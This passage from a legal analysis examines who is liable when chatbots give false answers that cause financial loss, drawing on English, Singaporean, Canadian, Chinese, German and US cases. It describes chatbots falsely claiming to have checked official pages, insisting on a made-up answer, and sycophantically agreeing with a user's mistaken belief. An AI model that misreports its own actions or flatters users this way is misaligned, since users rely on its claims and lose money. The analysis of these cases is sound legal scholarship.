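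The shop owner might try to combine the chatbot's words with the company's knowledge, but the Court of Appeal's decision in *Armstrong v Strain* (1952) is against her. Strain was selling a bungalow through an estate agent, Skinner, who told a married couple that any building society would lend £1,200 on it. They bought it for £2,400, and cracks soon appeared. The bungalow had subsided four times before and was not fit security for a loan. Strain knew facts that made Skinner's statement false but did not know Skinner was making it, and Skinner did not know those facts.

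In *Armstrong v Strain*, the couple argued that the law treats a seller and his agent as one person, so Skinner's words and Strain's knowledge together made a fraud. The court refused to combine two innocent states of mind into a dishonest one. The trial judge, Patrick Devlin, had also distinguished a fact that someone has heard and "pigeon-holed" in his brain from one of which he is fully conscious. Deceit requires conscious knowledge. An unread log on the developer's servers is even further from conscious knowledge than a half-forgotten fact. It proves that the chatbot's statement was false, but not that anyone at the company knew it was false.

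The shop owner has two possible arguments under *Armstrong*. First, Strain would have been liable if he had deliberately kept Skinner ignorant so that Skinner would mislead buyers. A developer that trained its chatbot to claim it had checked sources, because users trust such claims, would be in the same position. Second, Lord Justice Singleton thought that companies might need different treatment. If an officer of a company writes something untrue while many colleagues know the truth, a court may well find that the officer did not believe it or did not care whether it was true. The claimant must still show that one person was dishonest, but what the colleagues knew is evidence about that person.

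### The programmer's knowledge

The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) had to find a human state of mind behind a computer's actions in *Quoine v B2C2*. B2C2's program offered to sell ether, a cryptocurrency, for about 10 bitcoin each, far above the market price. A fault on Quoine's trading platform had left few other offers and triggered automatic orders to buy at the best available price. The programs traded with each other overnight. Quoine cancelled the trades and argued that the buyers had made a mistake and that B2C2 knew it.

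No human at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened, so the majority asked what its programmer, Mr Boonen, had known. The program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so it could do only what he had programmed it to do. Quoine lost on this point because he had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and had not set out to exploit other people's mistakes.

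*Quoine* was a dispute about mistake in contract, so it does not bind anyone on deceit, even in Singapore. Its method of looking to the programmer's state of mind also fits a trained model badly. Boonen chose the price of 10 bitcoin himself, but nobody at a chatbot developer writes the sentence "I have checked the official page". Engineers choose the training data and the behaviour to reward, and training then adjusts billions of numbers that together produce the sentence. The same question may get a different answer tomorrow. Asking what the programmer meant by the sentence is therefore futile. The trial judge in *Quoine* foresaw the difficulty and expected the law to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own".

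Other parts of the judgment are more useful to the shop owner. The court held that the programmer's knowledge matters up to the moment of the contract, so someone who discovers a flaw after writing the program and leaves it running to profit from it cannot rely on earlier ignorance. This is relevant to AI developers, who often learn about a model's deception after training, from tests or complaints. The court also held that the programmer need only foresee the type of mistake, not the particular one. But the majority set a demanding test, under which the programmer must have known that only a mistaken person would ever accept the offer.

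Lord Mance, who dissented, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning what was happening. Boonen himself emailed Quoine the next morning about a "major" database breakdown. For a chatbot, the equivalent question would be what an honest manager would have thought on seeing the answer next to the log, and the manager would have recognised that the answer was false. Lord Mance's approach makes sense for deciding whether a bargain should stand. Applying it to deceit would be a bigger step, because a company would then be liable for what its staff would have known if they had looked, while the test in *Derry v Peek* is what they actually believed.

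### Evidence from inside the company

The shop owner's best evidence would therefore be documents showing what particular people at the company knew. Suppose the developer ran 10,000 test conversations before release. In 500 of them the chatbot said that it had checked an official page, but the logs show that it had really done so in only 100. The other 400 claims were false. As a share of all conversations, that is:

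400/10,000 = 4%.

As a share of the claims to have checked a page, it is:

400/500 = 80%.

A manager who saw only the first figure could honestly think the chatbot was fairly reliable, but seeing the second would rule out an honest belief in its claims to have checked a page. If the released version had no web access, the second figure would be 100%, and anyone who knew that the chatbot lacked access and made these claims would know that every one of them was false.

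She would next want to know who decided to release the chatbot anyway. A memo in which a manager discusses the 80% figure and approves the launch would prove that somebody with authority knew about the figure. Her case would be stronger still if the same manager approved an advertisement saying that the chatbot "checks official sources". The advertisement is a statement by a person who knew it was misleading, so she would not need to combine words from one source with knowledge from another.

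Her claim would be much weaker if the testers had filed their report, the launch manager had never opened it, and the marketing department had taken its slogan from an old product plan. Under *Armstrong*, she could not then combine the testers' knowledge with the marketers' statement. She could use Singleton's remark to argue that the marketers did not care whether the slogan was true, but they might have been merely careless.

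Her reliance is easier to prove. The model's claim that it had checked need not be her only reason for ordering the refit, and she can plausibly say that without it she would have phoned the grant body. Lord Halsbury doubted in *Derry v Peek* whether anyone can identify which fact in a prospectus made him invest. A chat log is better evidence than Peek had, particularly if she asked where the answer came from and ordered the work straight afterwards. If she bases her case on the advertisement instead, she has to show that she saw it and that it influenced her.

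American law may suit this kind of deception slightly better. Under section 526 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a person commits fraud by claiming a basis for a statement that he knows he does not have. "I have checked the official page" is such a claim. But section 526 also depends on what a person knew, so the problem of attribution remains.

### Knowing that some answers are false

Every developer knows that its chatbot sometimes says false things, but its natural defence is that this differs from knowing that a given answer is false. If 2% of answers are wrong, the company can honestly believe each one, because each is very probably right. Similarly, a newspaper editor knows that tomorrow's edition will probably contain an error, but people don't consider printing the paper fraud.

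The closest ruling so far supports the developer, although it concerned defamation. In *Walters v OpenAI*, a radio host sued in Georgia after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the host had been accused of embezzlement. According to the ABA Journal, his lawyer argued that a prudent person would not "unleash a system on the public that makes up random false statements". The judge replied in May 2025 that a publisher is not negligent merely because it knows it can make a mistake, since otherwise OpenAI would be liable for every error, however careful it had been (quoted in Goldman 2025, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*).

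As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. This standard is close to Herschell's definition of fraud. OpenAI's expert testified that the company had made industry-leading efforts to avoid such errors, and Walters did not challenge that evidence. Gibson Dunn, OpenAI's lawyers, say he had no evidence that the company knew of or recklessly disregarded the risk that this user would receive false output.

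Goldman takes the ruling to imply that steps against hallucination always rule out actual malice. That would be too generous to a developer in the shop owner's case, because general efforts to reduce errors are good evidence that a company cares about the truth, but they do not show that a manager still believed a particular kind of claim after seeing tests in which 80% of such claims were false. The ruling is also a weak precedent, because Walters admitted that he suffered no actual damage and the journalist had not believed the answer.

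The comparison with a newspaper also fails because an editor would drop a story they knew was wrong, whereas a developer can let a false answer through despite having the evidence to catch it. When a chatbot falsely says that it has opened a page, the developer's server already holds a log showing that it did not, and a simple program could check the answer against that log before the user sees it. There is usually no such record for a hallucination such as an invented grant rule. The developer's staff were careless at most if they never thought of checking the log, but under *Derry v Peek* they were fraudulent if they decided against it because they did not want to know the result. German courts can be stricter about confident assertions that have no basis.

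The developer's defence therefore works for ordinary errors, but it fails when someone responsible knows that a particular kind of statement is usually false and lets the chatbot keep making it. No court has said how often such statements must be false before an honest belief in them becomes impossible.

### What the UK Taskforce and recent lawsuits add

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce accepts that a chatbot's false statement could lead to liability in deceit. As quoted by Freshfields, it requires the developer or user to have intended the false output, or been "reckless about whether it was true or false", and also to have intended somebody to believe it. According to A&O Shearman, a human need not have reviewed each output, but humans must have been sufficiently involved in the parameters, objectives or deployment of the communication. Slaughter and May describe the requirement as sufficient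 knowledge of the representation's "parameters".

This would clearly cover a business that told its chatbot to assure customers that refits qualify, knowing that they did not. It is less clear whether it is enough for a developer to know only that the chatbot often makes false claims of that kind. Since nobody has to review each answer, there is a good argument that knowledge about a narrow class of answers can be enough. New Law Journal's *Chatbots in the dock as AI liability questions mount* (2026) summarises the more pessimistic view of Mary Young, of the law firm Kingsley Napley, that fraudulent intent is difficult to prove when a system produces false information without human involvement.

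Claimants have started to avoid this difficulty by suing over what the company said about its product. A business owner says that ChatGPT gave her faulty confidentiality agreements, which left her intellectual property vulnerable. According to the Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance*, she accuses OpenAI of misrepresenting what the model can do, both negligently and intentionally. These are still only allegations, but her loss appears to be purely financial, so her case is closer to the shop owner's than *Walters* is.

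A Delaware decision gives such claims some support. Bloomberg Government's *Chancery Rejects AI Washing and Hype in Fraud Case* (2026) reports that Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick granted partial summary judgment in a fraud case about inflated claims for AI. Companies sometimes defend exaggerated advertising as "puffery", meaning praise too vague for anyone to rely on. The decision suggests that this defence may fail when a company attracts investment by presenting its AI as a working product and the product does not work as described. It may help the shop owner less, because the shop owner is a user rather than an investor and "your helpful assistant" is much vaguer than a claim that a product works.

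CMS expect claimants to rely more on implied statements, because a knowingly false sentence in an advertisement is hard to find. A company that sells a research assistant might imply that it knows of no serious reason to distrust the assistant's claims about its own research. Investors in complex financial products have tried similar arguments, but CMS note that one such claim, against Credit Suisse, failed at trial in 2023.

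The activist Robby Starbuck has tried to use a chatbot's statements as evidence of its developer's intent. In his defamation suit against Google, he alleges that the company deliberately built bias against him into its model, and he says the chatbot told him so. According to Claims Journal, the judge thought in July 2026 that it was premature to discount that possibility on a motion to dismiss. The chatbot's account should carry little weight at trial without supporting documents, because the chatbot may have invented it, just as Starbuck alleges it invented facts about him.

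### Whether testing increases the risk

Since fraud depends on what people know, a developer that tests for deception may create evidence against itself. If two developers release equally deceptive chatbots and only one has measured the 80% rate, only that developer has a document that could prove fraud. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise other developers not to run the test.

Herschell's rule about deliberate ignorance is meant to prevent this. A company that avoids a test because it fears the result is no better off than one that runs it. But the claimant has to prove that fear was the reason, and a company can usually point to other reasons, such as cost or a launch date. Legal privilege, which keeps a client's communications with its lawyers confidential, may also hide the advice. English courts make an exception for advice that furthers a fraud, but a claimant needs some evidence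 of the fraud to use the exception.

Testing can also protect a developer. If the developer finds the 80% rate, fixes the problem and tests again, the second result supports an honest belief in the chatbot's claims. If it cannot fix the problem, it can display a list of the pages the chatbot actually opened, which makes users less likely to believe a false claim. A developer that measures the rate, does nothing and keeps advertising the chatbot as reliable risks liability for fraud. One that has cut the rate from 80% to 20% and wants to launch cannot be sure whether it would be liable.

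That uncertainty gives companies a reason to measure less precisely, even though engineers need the more precise figures. A report that 4% of conversations contain a false claim looks harmless in court, while a report that 80% of one kind of claim are false looks terrible, although both describe the same 400 conversations.

Negligence law normally encourages developers to test their models, because a developer that skips an obvious test looks careless if somebody gets hurt. That incentive is much weaker when the loss is purely financial. The developer of a free chatbot probably owes the shop owner no duty of care, so she cannot sue it for failing to test, but she might be able to sue it for fraud if it tested and ignored the result.

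## What courts have decided about chatbots and earlier information suppliers

Courts have ruled on very few claims for money lost through a chatbot's answer. In the two best-known cases, a Canadian tribunal awarded an airline passenger C$812.02 and a Chinese court awarded a college applicant nothing. Older cases about stock tickers, databases and credit ratings are a better guide in one respect, because the judges had to explain why only some information suppliers owe a duty of care.

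### Moffatt v Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Civil Resolution Tribunal case, Jake Moffatt had flown from Vancouver to Toronto in November 2022 after a grandmother died. Before booking, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It answered that passengers could claim the reduced fare after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but linked to a page on the same website that ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt paid full price for two one-way tickets and claimed within the 90 days. An airline employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but Air Canada offered only a C$200 coupon.

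Moffatt, who had no lawyer, brought a small claim for C$880. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. He found that the airline owed Moffatt a duty of care as its customer and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. He also found it reasonable for Moffatt to rely on the chatbot, because a customer cannot know that one part of a website is right and another wrong.

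On reliance, Rivers was more generous to the claimant than the UK Supreme Court was in *Steel v NRAM*, where the lender lost because it had not checked its own file. Moffatt could also have found the right answer with one click, but Moffatt was a consumer asking an airline about the airline's rules, while the lender was a professional dealing with its own loan. The shop owner in variant C, who asks the grant body about its own grant, is in much the same position as Moffatt.

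The damages were C$650.88, which Rivers calculated as the difference between the fares Moffatt paid and the bereavement fares. (He made two addition errors of ten dollars each. Correctly added, his figures give C$670.88.) Interest and tribunal fees made up the rest of the C$812.02. The award looks like contract damages, since it gave Moffatt the discount the chatbot had described. It also makes sense in tort, because with a correct answer Moffatt would have applied before flying, and Air Canada would presumably have granted the discount. The shop owner's damages would stay at £12,000, because a correct answer would not have won her a grant.

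The ruling binds no other court, and it gives little reasoning on the points that would matter most in a larger case. In a message to other private law scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision that analysed the problem rather superficially. Rivers found a duty in one sentence, without discussing *Livent*. He did not say what a careful airline would have done, so he came close to inferring carelessness from the error itself. He also had little evidence from Air Canada, which supplied no information about the nature of its chatbot and relied on contract terms without producing them. Moffatt used the chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may have worked quite differently from a modern language model.

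*If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (Schneier on Security, 2026) reads *Moffatt* as a potential precedent for a general duty of care on companies that use chatbots. It argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, which would make it easier to attribute a chatbot's words to a company. But the essay also assumes that a company would be liable for inaccuracies in summaries written by its human employees. Publishers have usually escaped liability for such inaccuracies when the only harm was financial.

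### The Hangzhou hallucination case

In June 2025 a man surnamed Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about applying to a college, and it described a campus that did not exist. When he objected, it replied that the information was correct and offered him 100,000 yuan (about $14,400) if it was wrong. It corrected the error only after he showed it information from the college's website, and then suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued the developer there for 9,999 yuan. The court dismissed the claim in December 2025, and neither side appealed, as Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* reports.

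Liang first argued that the chatbot's offer of compensation bound the developer. The court disagreed, because an AI is not a legal person and cannot act as a company's agent or messenger. The developer had not used the model to convey any promise of its own, and the court thought that social and commercial custom did not yet make it reasonable to rely on a promise a chatbot had generated at random.

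The next issue was whether the developer could be liable without fault, as manufacturers of defective products can be. According to *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* (2026), a report in the Chinese legal newspaper Zhejiang Fazhi Bao, the court classed the chatbot as a service. It reasoned that a general chatbot has no specific use to inspect its quality against, that its answers are not usually highly dangerous, and that its provider cannot adequately predict or control them. It also feared that strict liability would hold back the industry. Liang therefore had to prove fault under the Civil Code.

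Liang said the false answer had made him miss the chance to apply and spend money on checking facts and enforcing his rights. The court treated this as harm to purely economic interests rather than to "absolute" rights such as property or personality rights. Such harm did not by itself make the developer's conduct unlawful, so Liang also had to show that the developer had breached a duty of care. The court did not rule out recovery for pure economic loss, so a claimant who proved a breach, a loss and a causal link could in principle win.

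The court set out three duties:

- Providers must strictly screen out content that the law prohibits.
- They must warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, with a direct and timely warning where major interests are at stake.
- They must use the technical measures that are standard in the industry to make answers more reliable, but need not guarantee that every answer is accurate.

The developer had put notices on its welcome page, in its user agreement and on the chat screen. According to a later report in Zhejiang Fazhi Bao (2026), the chat-screen notice told users that the content was for reference only and that they should judge it carefully. The developer also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before answering. The court found that the developer was not at fault.

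Liang also offered no evidence that he had missed an application or spent any money, and the court found that the false answer had not materially affected his decisions. He had discovered the truth himself, and legal experts told Zhejiang Fazhi Bao that this made the case unusual.

The shop owner would do better on loss and causation because she has a builder's invoice and a chat log. She would still struggle to prove fault against a developer with similar warnings and technology. Her best argument would be the duty to warn at the right moment. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026), written by lawyers at King & Wood Mallesons, describes this duty as applying to professional queries that involve personal or property safety. It is unclear whether a £30,000 building decision would count. The full judgment was not public when the lawyers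 wrote, so its exact wording is hard to check.

### Rulings and lawsuits in 2026

Two German courts have since held companies responsible for what their AI said, although neither case compensated a user for a financial loss.

In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm ruled against Aesthetify, a cosmetic treatment business. Its website chatbot had falsely told an enquirer that the two doctors who ran the business, "Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick", were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. When asked again, the chatbot gave them specialist titles that do not exist. The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which brought the case and has published the judgment, won an injunction and €260 for the cost of its warning letter.

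Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously and that its source material contained nothing false about the doctors' qualifications. The court replied that the chatbot was a technical tool under the company's control. As evidence, it cited the instruction and filter that Aesthetify had added after the complaint, which stopped the chatbot from calling anyone a specialist. A repair can therefore count against the company that makes it, as with the updates that the UK Taskforce discussed. The ruling was not final as of June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

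The other defendant was Google. Its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results, had linked a publishing house and its parent company to subscription scams, apparently by confusing them with other businesses. A regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction (LG München I, 2026). Google said it had only displayed other people's information, but the court treated the summaries as Google's own content. According to PPC Land, it did so because the summaries used their own words and made claims found in no source, and because victims would otherwise have had no remedy.

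The UK Taskforce, by contrast, doubts that a developer makes a statement to users through its model. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the Munich court's theory of liability unusual, although the falsehood was ordinary. The theory would help the shop owner show that the developer made the chatbot's statement, but not that the developer owed her a duty of care. The publishers were suing over their reputation, so they did not have to show that anyone owed them such a duty.

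In the United States, an insurer is trying to recover money it spent because somebody else relied on ChatGPT. A woman claiming disability benefits used ChatGPT for legal advice and to draft court documents. Nippon Life Insurance Company of America (2026) sued OpenAI in Illinois for interfering with a contract, practising law without a licence and abuse of process. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies* (2026) says Nippon had defeated two frivolous lawsuits from the woman and wants its legal costs back. In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that Nippon should pursue the people who misuse ChatGPT, according to Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026).

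Nippon's loss is purely financial, but it cannot sue for negligent misstatement because it never relied on ChatGPT. The woman did rely on it. She and the business owner who is suing OpenAI over her confidentiality agreements are both in a position closer to the shop owner's.

Claims for death and injury remain more prominent than claims for financial loss. *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (Gibson, 2026) reports on three suits filed in San Francisco in October. Their allegations include wrongful death and encouragement of suicide.

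### Stock tickers, databases and credit ratings

American courts were already dealing with false information sent by machine a century ago. In *Jaillet v Cashman* (1923), Dow Jones had reported on its stock ticker that the US Supreme Court had ruled stock dividends taxable as income, when the Court had ruled the opposite. Jaillet saw the report at his broker's office, sold shares, and lost money when the market recovered. The trial judge compared the ticker to a newspaper, which owes its readers no duty of care merely because they read it, and dismissed his claim. New York's highest court upheld the dismissal.

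In *Daniel v Dow Jones* (1987), a New York City judge dismissed a claim by a subscriber who paid for an electronic news service that he could search from his computer. Daniel said he had lost money investing in reliance on a report about a Canadian oil company, which did not say that its prices were in Canadian dollars. He had a contract with Dow Jones, but he was one of thousands of subscribers who could read the same report, and the judge saw no special relationship between them.

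The claimant did better in *Independent School District v Statistical Tabulating* (1973), where a federal judge in Illinois refused to throw out a Minnesota school district's negligence claim against a data-processing company it had no contract with. The district had hired an appraiser to value its buildings for insurance, and the appraiser passed the calculations to the company, which allegedly got them wrong. After a fire, the district found that it had bought too little insurance. The company had not caused the fire, so the loss from its alleged errors was the insurance money the district would otherwise have received. The ruling came before trial and did not decide whether the company had been careless.

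The most instructive case for AI is *ABN AMRO v Bathurst Regional Council* (2014), from the Federal Court of Australia. ABN AMRO, a bank, created complicated investment notes and paid the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) to rate them. S&P gave them AAA, its highest rating. Local councils in New South Wales bought the notes and lost more than 90% of their money in the financial crisis. S&P had relied on the bank's model without properly checking it, and one important input, a measure of market fluctuation, was far too low.

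S&P had never dealt with the councils and did not know which investors would buy. It still owed them a duty of care, because it knew that the rating would reach potential buyers of these particular notes and that they would use it to decide whether to buy. Investors could not realistically work out the risk for themselves. The size of the note issue also limited S&P's liability, so Cardozo's concern about liability for an indeterminate amount did not apply. S&P's disclaimers did not protect it from liability.

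*Winter v G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), a bodily injury case, shows how strongly American courts protect publishers. Two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, and both needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy. The court also refused to treat the ideas in a book as a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products, because pilots use them as tools, much like a compass.

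| Case | Did the supplier know who would use the information? | Did it know the specific purpose? | Was the information tailored to it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Jaillet* | No | No | No | Claim failed |
| *Daniel* | Yes, as a subscriber | No | No | Claim failed |
| *Statistical Tabulating* | Apparently, through the appraiser | Yes: insurance | Yes | Claim could proceed |
| *Bathurst* | Only as a class of investors | Yes: buying the notes | Yes | Claim succeeded |
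| *Winter* | No | Only in general | No | Claim failed |
| *Moffatt* | As a website customer | Yes: buying a flight | Partly | Claim succeeded |

In the successful claims, the supplier knew what decision the information was for and had prepared it for that kind of decision. Whether the supplier knew the user's name mattered less. The councils won against S&P even though it could not have named them, and Daniel lost to Dow Jones, which could have looked him up in its subscriber list.

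### A chatbot's answer to one user

By that standard, the outcome depends largely on what the user asks. If the shop owner asks which grants exist for small businesses, she gets something like an encyclopedia entry, and *Daniel* is the closest precedent. If she describes her shop and her £30,000 refit and asks whether the grant will pay for it, the answer is about her transaction and useful to almost nobody else, so it looks more like the school district's insurance figures.

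A chatbot composes a new answer from the facts that the user supplies. A developer could object that the service in *Daniel* was also interactive, since Daniel chose what to search for and the computer responded to him. But the computer only found a report that a journalist had already written for everyone.

The harder objection is that nobody at the developer reads the conversation, whereas people at S&P and Statistical Tabulating knew what job they were doing. *Bathurst* helps the shop owner a little, because S&P owed a duty to investors it had never heard of. But S&P had chosen to rate one set of notes for sale, whereas the developer of a general chatbot has not chosen to advise on shop grants. The better view is that a tailored answer is similar in content to the information in the cases claimants won, but that variant A remains doubtful because the developer does not know about the transaction.

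Deployers have more reason to worry about *Bathurst*. A bank that uses another company's model to run its mortgage chatbot knows what customers will use the answers for. If it accepts the developer's test results without running its own tests, it will have done roughly what S&P did with ABN AMRO's model.

### American free-speech limits and Section 230

In the United States, the First Amendment's protection of speech and the press would also be an obstacle for the shop owner. It applies to private lawsuits because a court that orders damages for speech is using state power. The judge in *Daniel* also cited press freedom as a reason to dismiss the claim. In *Winter*, the appeals court feared that a duty to verify books would discourage publishers from sharing ideas.

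Jane Bambauer, a law professor, applies this history to language models in *Negligent AI Speech* (2023). People have always given each other bad advice on a huge scale, and courts have held them liable for it only in limited circumstances. She treats the duty of care as the main way courts keep negligence law from restricting too much speech, and expects duty to be central for AI as well.

The First Amendment does not protect all bad advice. Clients can sue their lawyers for malpractice, and section 552 makes some people liable for careless business information. In *Lowe v SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that a publisher of investment newsletters did not have to register as an investment adviser, because the newsletters gave every reader the same advice and were not tailored to anyone's portfolio. The Court was interpreting a statute, not deciding a negligence claim, but its reasoning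 suggests that a chatbot's answer about one person's money deserves less protection than a newsletter, so the speech cases and the duty cases lead to similar results.

A developer might reply that the chatbot's output is speech regardless of who receives it. In *Garcia v Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida declined to accept this argument at an early stage of a case about a teenager's suicide. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeal court reviewed the ruling.

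The other American obstacle is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. It bars treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that somebody else provided, so a website is generally not liable for its users' posts. The protection does not cover information that the service helped to create or develop. Language models write their own sentences, but they are trained on other people's text and often summarise web pages, so lawyers disagree about how far Section 230 protects the companies that provide them.

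Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley concluded in *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) that whether Section 230 applies depends on the technical details of how a system produces its output, and that AI should not have blanket immunity. They warned that the courts' choices would influence how companies design their models. Section 230 may well apply if a chatbot copies a false sentence from a web page and names the page, but it is much less likely to apply if the chatbot invents a grant rule. This distinction would give developers a reason to quote sources instead of paraphrasing them, which might make errors easier to trace but would not make the sources accurate.

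When a chatbot is sycophantic, its developer could make a stranger argument, that the chatbot merely repeated information the user had provided. The shop owner, for example, was the first to say that the grant would cover the refit. This argument should fail because the chatbot misled her by agreeing with an opinion she already had, and that agreement came from the model.

Claimants may try to avoid Section 230 by attacking a product's design instead of its words. Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence* expects Nippon to try this, following lawsuits over child safety that produced verdicts against Meta in March 2026. In one of them the jury awarded $6 million. The shop owner could similarly argue that the developer designed a chatbot that abandons correct answers under pressure. Even if that argument defeats Section 230, she still has to overcome the rule against recovering pure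 economic loss.

### Why so few cases reach judgment

Decided cases are a poor sample of the losses that chatbots cause. Suppose chatbots cost 10,000 people £500 each. Only 200 trace the loss to a chatbot and complain, and companies refund 150 of them. Of the remaining 50, five sue, and four of those settle. The public record would contain one judgment for £500, although the total loss was £5 million.

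A Toronto BMW dealership's chatbot offered a customer named Giacomelli C$27,162.79 for a used car, and the dealership then refused to honour the offer. It changed its mind after CBC News contacted it, according to The Drive, so no court had to decide whether the offer was binding. The sales manager said an employee's miscommunication had led the chatbot to mistake the amount Giacomelli still owed for the price the dealership would pay.

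George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that parties tend to settle when they agree about who would win, so the cases that reach judgment are disproportionately those with uncertain outcomes. A business whose chatbot has made an obvious and embarrassing mistake has good reason to pay quietly. If most do, the published cases understate how often businesses compensate customers.

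The theory fits small claims less well. Air Canada fought over a few hundred dollars with a weak argument, perhaps because losing would cost so little. For free chatbots, the bias may be in the opposite direction, because a user with a modest loss and a doubtful claim may never find a lawyer, which leaves the developer with nothing to settle. The shortage of judgments against developers could mean that few people lose money, that few can prove it, or that few think a claim is worth bringing. Zhejiang Fazhi Bao found people on Chinese social media complaining that they had lost money by following AI investment advice, but in China's first ruling on a hallucination, the claimant could not prove that he had lost anything.

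## How German, French and other civil law systems treat the same loss

In England, the shop owner's claim over a free chatbot's answer probably fails because the developer owed her no duty of care. Most of continental Europe has civil law, in which judges start from a code enacted by parliament. The codes differ a good deal on purely financial loss. German tort law protects a list of interests that does not include money. French tort law has no such list, so her £12,000 counts as damage like any other, and the remaining issues are fault and causation.

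### Germany's list of protected interests

Section 823(1) of the German Civil Code makes people liable if they intentionally or negligently injure somebody's "life, body, health, freedom, property or another right", in the translation *German Civil Code (BGB)*. German courts confine "another right" to rights that hold against everybody, such as a patent. Nobody has a right of that kind to keep their overall wealth intact, so the phrase does not cover loss that is only financial.

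German power-cut cases therefore have much the same results as *Spartan Steel*. In 1964 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, compensated a farmer whose eggs had spoiled in their incubators during a power cut, because the eggs were his property. In 1958 it had refused compensation to a factory owner who lost only production. The factory owner relied on the right to an established business, which courts had accepted as "another right", but the court held that this right protects only against interference aimed at the business itself. A chatbot's wrong answer about a grant is not aimed at the shop, so the shop owner could not rely on this right either.

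A company's reputation counts as a right under section 823(1), which is why the Munich court in LG München I could protect two publishers from Google's false summaries. The summaries also advised readers, among other things, not to pay unjustified demands. If a customer had mistaken a genuine invoice for part of the supposed scam and withheld payment, section 823(1) would not cover the resulting late fees. Section 824 would not cover them either. It makes people liable for careless false statements that damage somebody's credit or livelihood, even if the loss is purely financial, but it compensates the person the statement is about, not the person who believes it.

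Section 823(2) is more useful to someone who has only lost money. It imposes liability for breaking a statute meant to protect other people, and some of these statutes, such as the criminal law of fraud, protect wealth. Courts also treat the licensing rule in the German Banking Act as one of them, so a company whose chatbot recommends investments to individual users might be liable if it needed a licence and didn't have one.

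The most promising statute for a claim over advice about a shop grant is Germany's Legal Services Act, which restricts who may advise on another person's individual legal affairs. In 2021 the Federal Court of Justice held that a program for assembling contracts did not provide a legal service, because it worked from standard questions rather than an individual customer's case. A chatbot that discusses one shop's refit is closer to individual advice. But someone who asks whether a grant covers her plans may want only general information, and a court could well treat the answer as general information too.

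### How German courts use contracts to fill the gap

Contract claims in Germany cover purely financial loss, and section 280(1) presumes that a party who breaks a contract was at fault. Tort law is less favourable to claimants even when it applies. Under section 831, for instance, an employer can escape liability for harm a worker causes by proving that it chose and supervised the worker carefully. These differences have given German judges good reason to find a contract in cases where an English judge would look for a duty of care.

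The paying subscriber in variant B already has a contract. She would have to show that the developer had promised something better than the answer she received, which is difficult if it promised only a general assistant. If she did, the developer would have to prove that it had taken proper care, whereas in England she would have to prove that it had been careless.

In variant A she might also have a contract, because accepting terms of use can create one without any payment. However, that contract may not include a promise to advise her. Section 675(2) also counts against her claim, because it says that someone who merely gives advice or a recommendation does not have to pay for the resulting loss unless a contract, tort law or another statute makes him liable.

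The courts have softened this by inferring a contract to supply information. They do so when the information is plainly important to the person asking and will be the basis for a major decision, especially if the person answering is an expert or has a financial interest. Banks have often been the defendants. The shop owner can show that the information was plainly important and would guide a major decision, because she told the chatbot about her £30,000 refit. She would struggle more to show that a developer offering a free general chatbot seemed willing to be bound to advise her on grants. A notice that the chatbot can make mistakes makes this even harder.

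She would at least have less trouble attributing the answer to the company. In a 2012 case about an airline's online booking system, the Federal Court of Justice held that an automated message comes from the business using the computer, and that its meaning depends on how a human recipient would understand it. The Hamm court took a similar view of Aesthetify's chatbot. The UK Taskforce was more doubtful about English law on this point.

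German contracts can also protect people who are not parties to them. In a 1994 case, the owner of a house hired an expert to value it for a sale. The expert missed serious damage to the roof, and the buyer relied on his report. The Federal Court of Justice held that the expert's contract with the seller also protected the buyer, even though the seller's side had kept the expert from inspecting part of the attic. The expert knew that a buyer would probably read the report, and the buyer had no adequate contract claim against the expert.

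The investor in variant D would have to show that the developer could recognise that its contract with the shop owner was meant to protect people like him. He is unlikely to manage this if she simply forwarded him an answer from a general chatbot. He would have a better argument if she had typed "I'll send this to my investor, who will decide whether to pay", but he would still need the court to treat that message as notice to the developer, even though no employee had read it.

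In variant C, the defendant is a public body. Section 839 and the German constitution together make the state liable when its officials breach their duties to members of the public, even if the loss is purely financial. German courts expect official information to be correct, clear and complete. If the officials were only negligent, the claimant must first show that she cannot get compensation elsewhere. A court would probably regard choosing and supervising the chatbot as official conduct, although no official wrote the answer.

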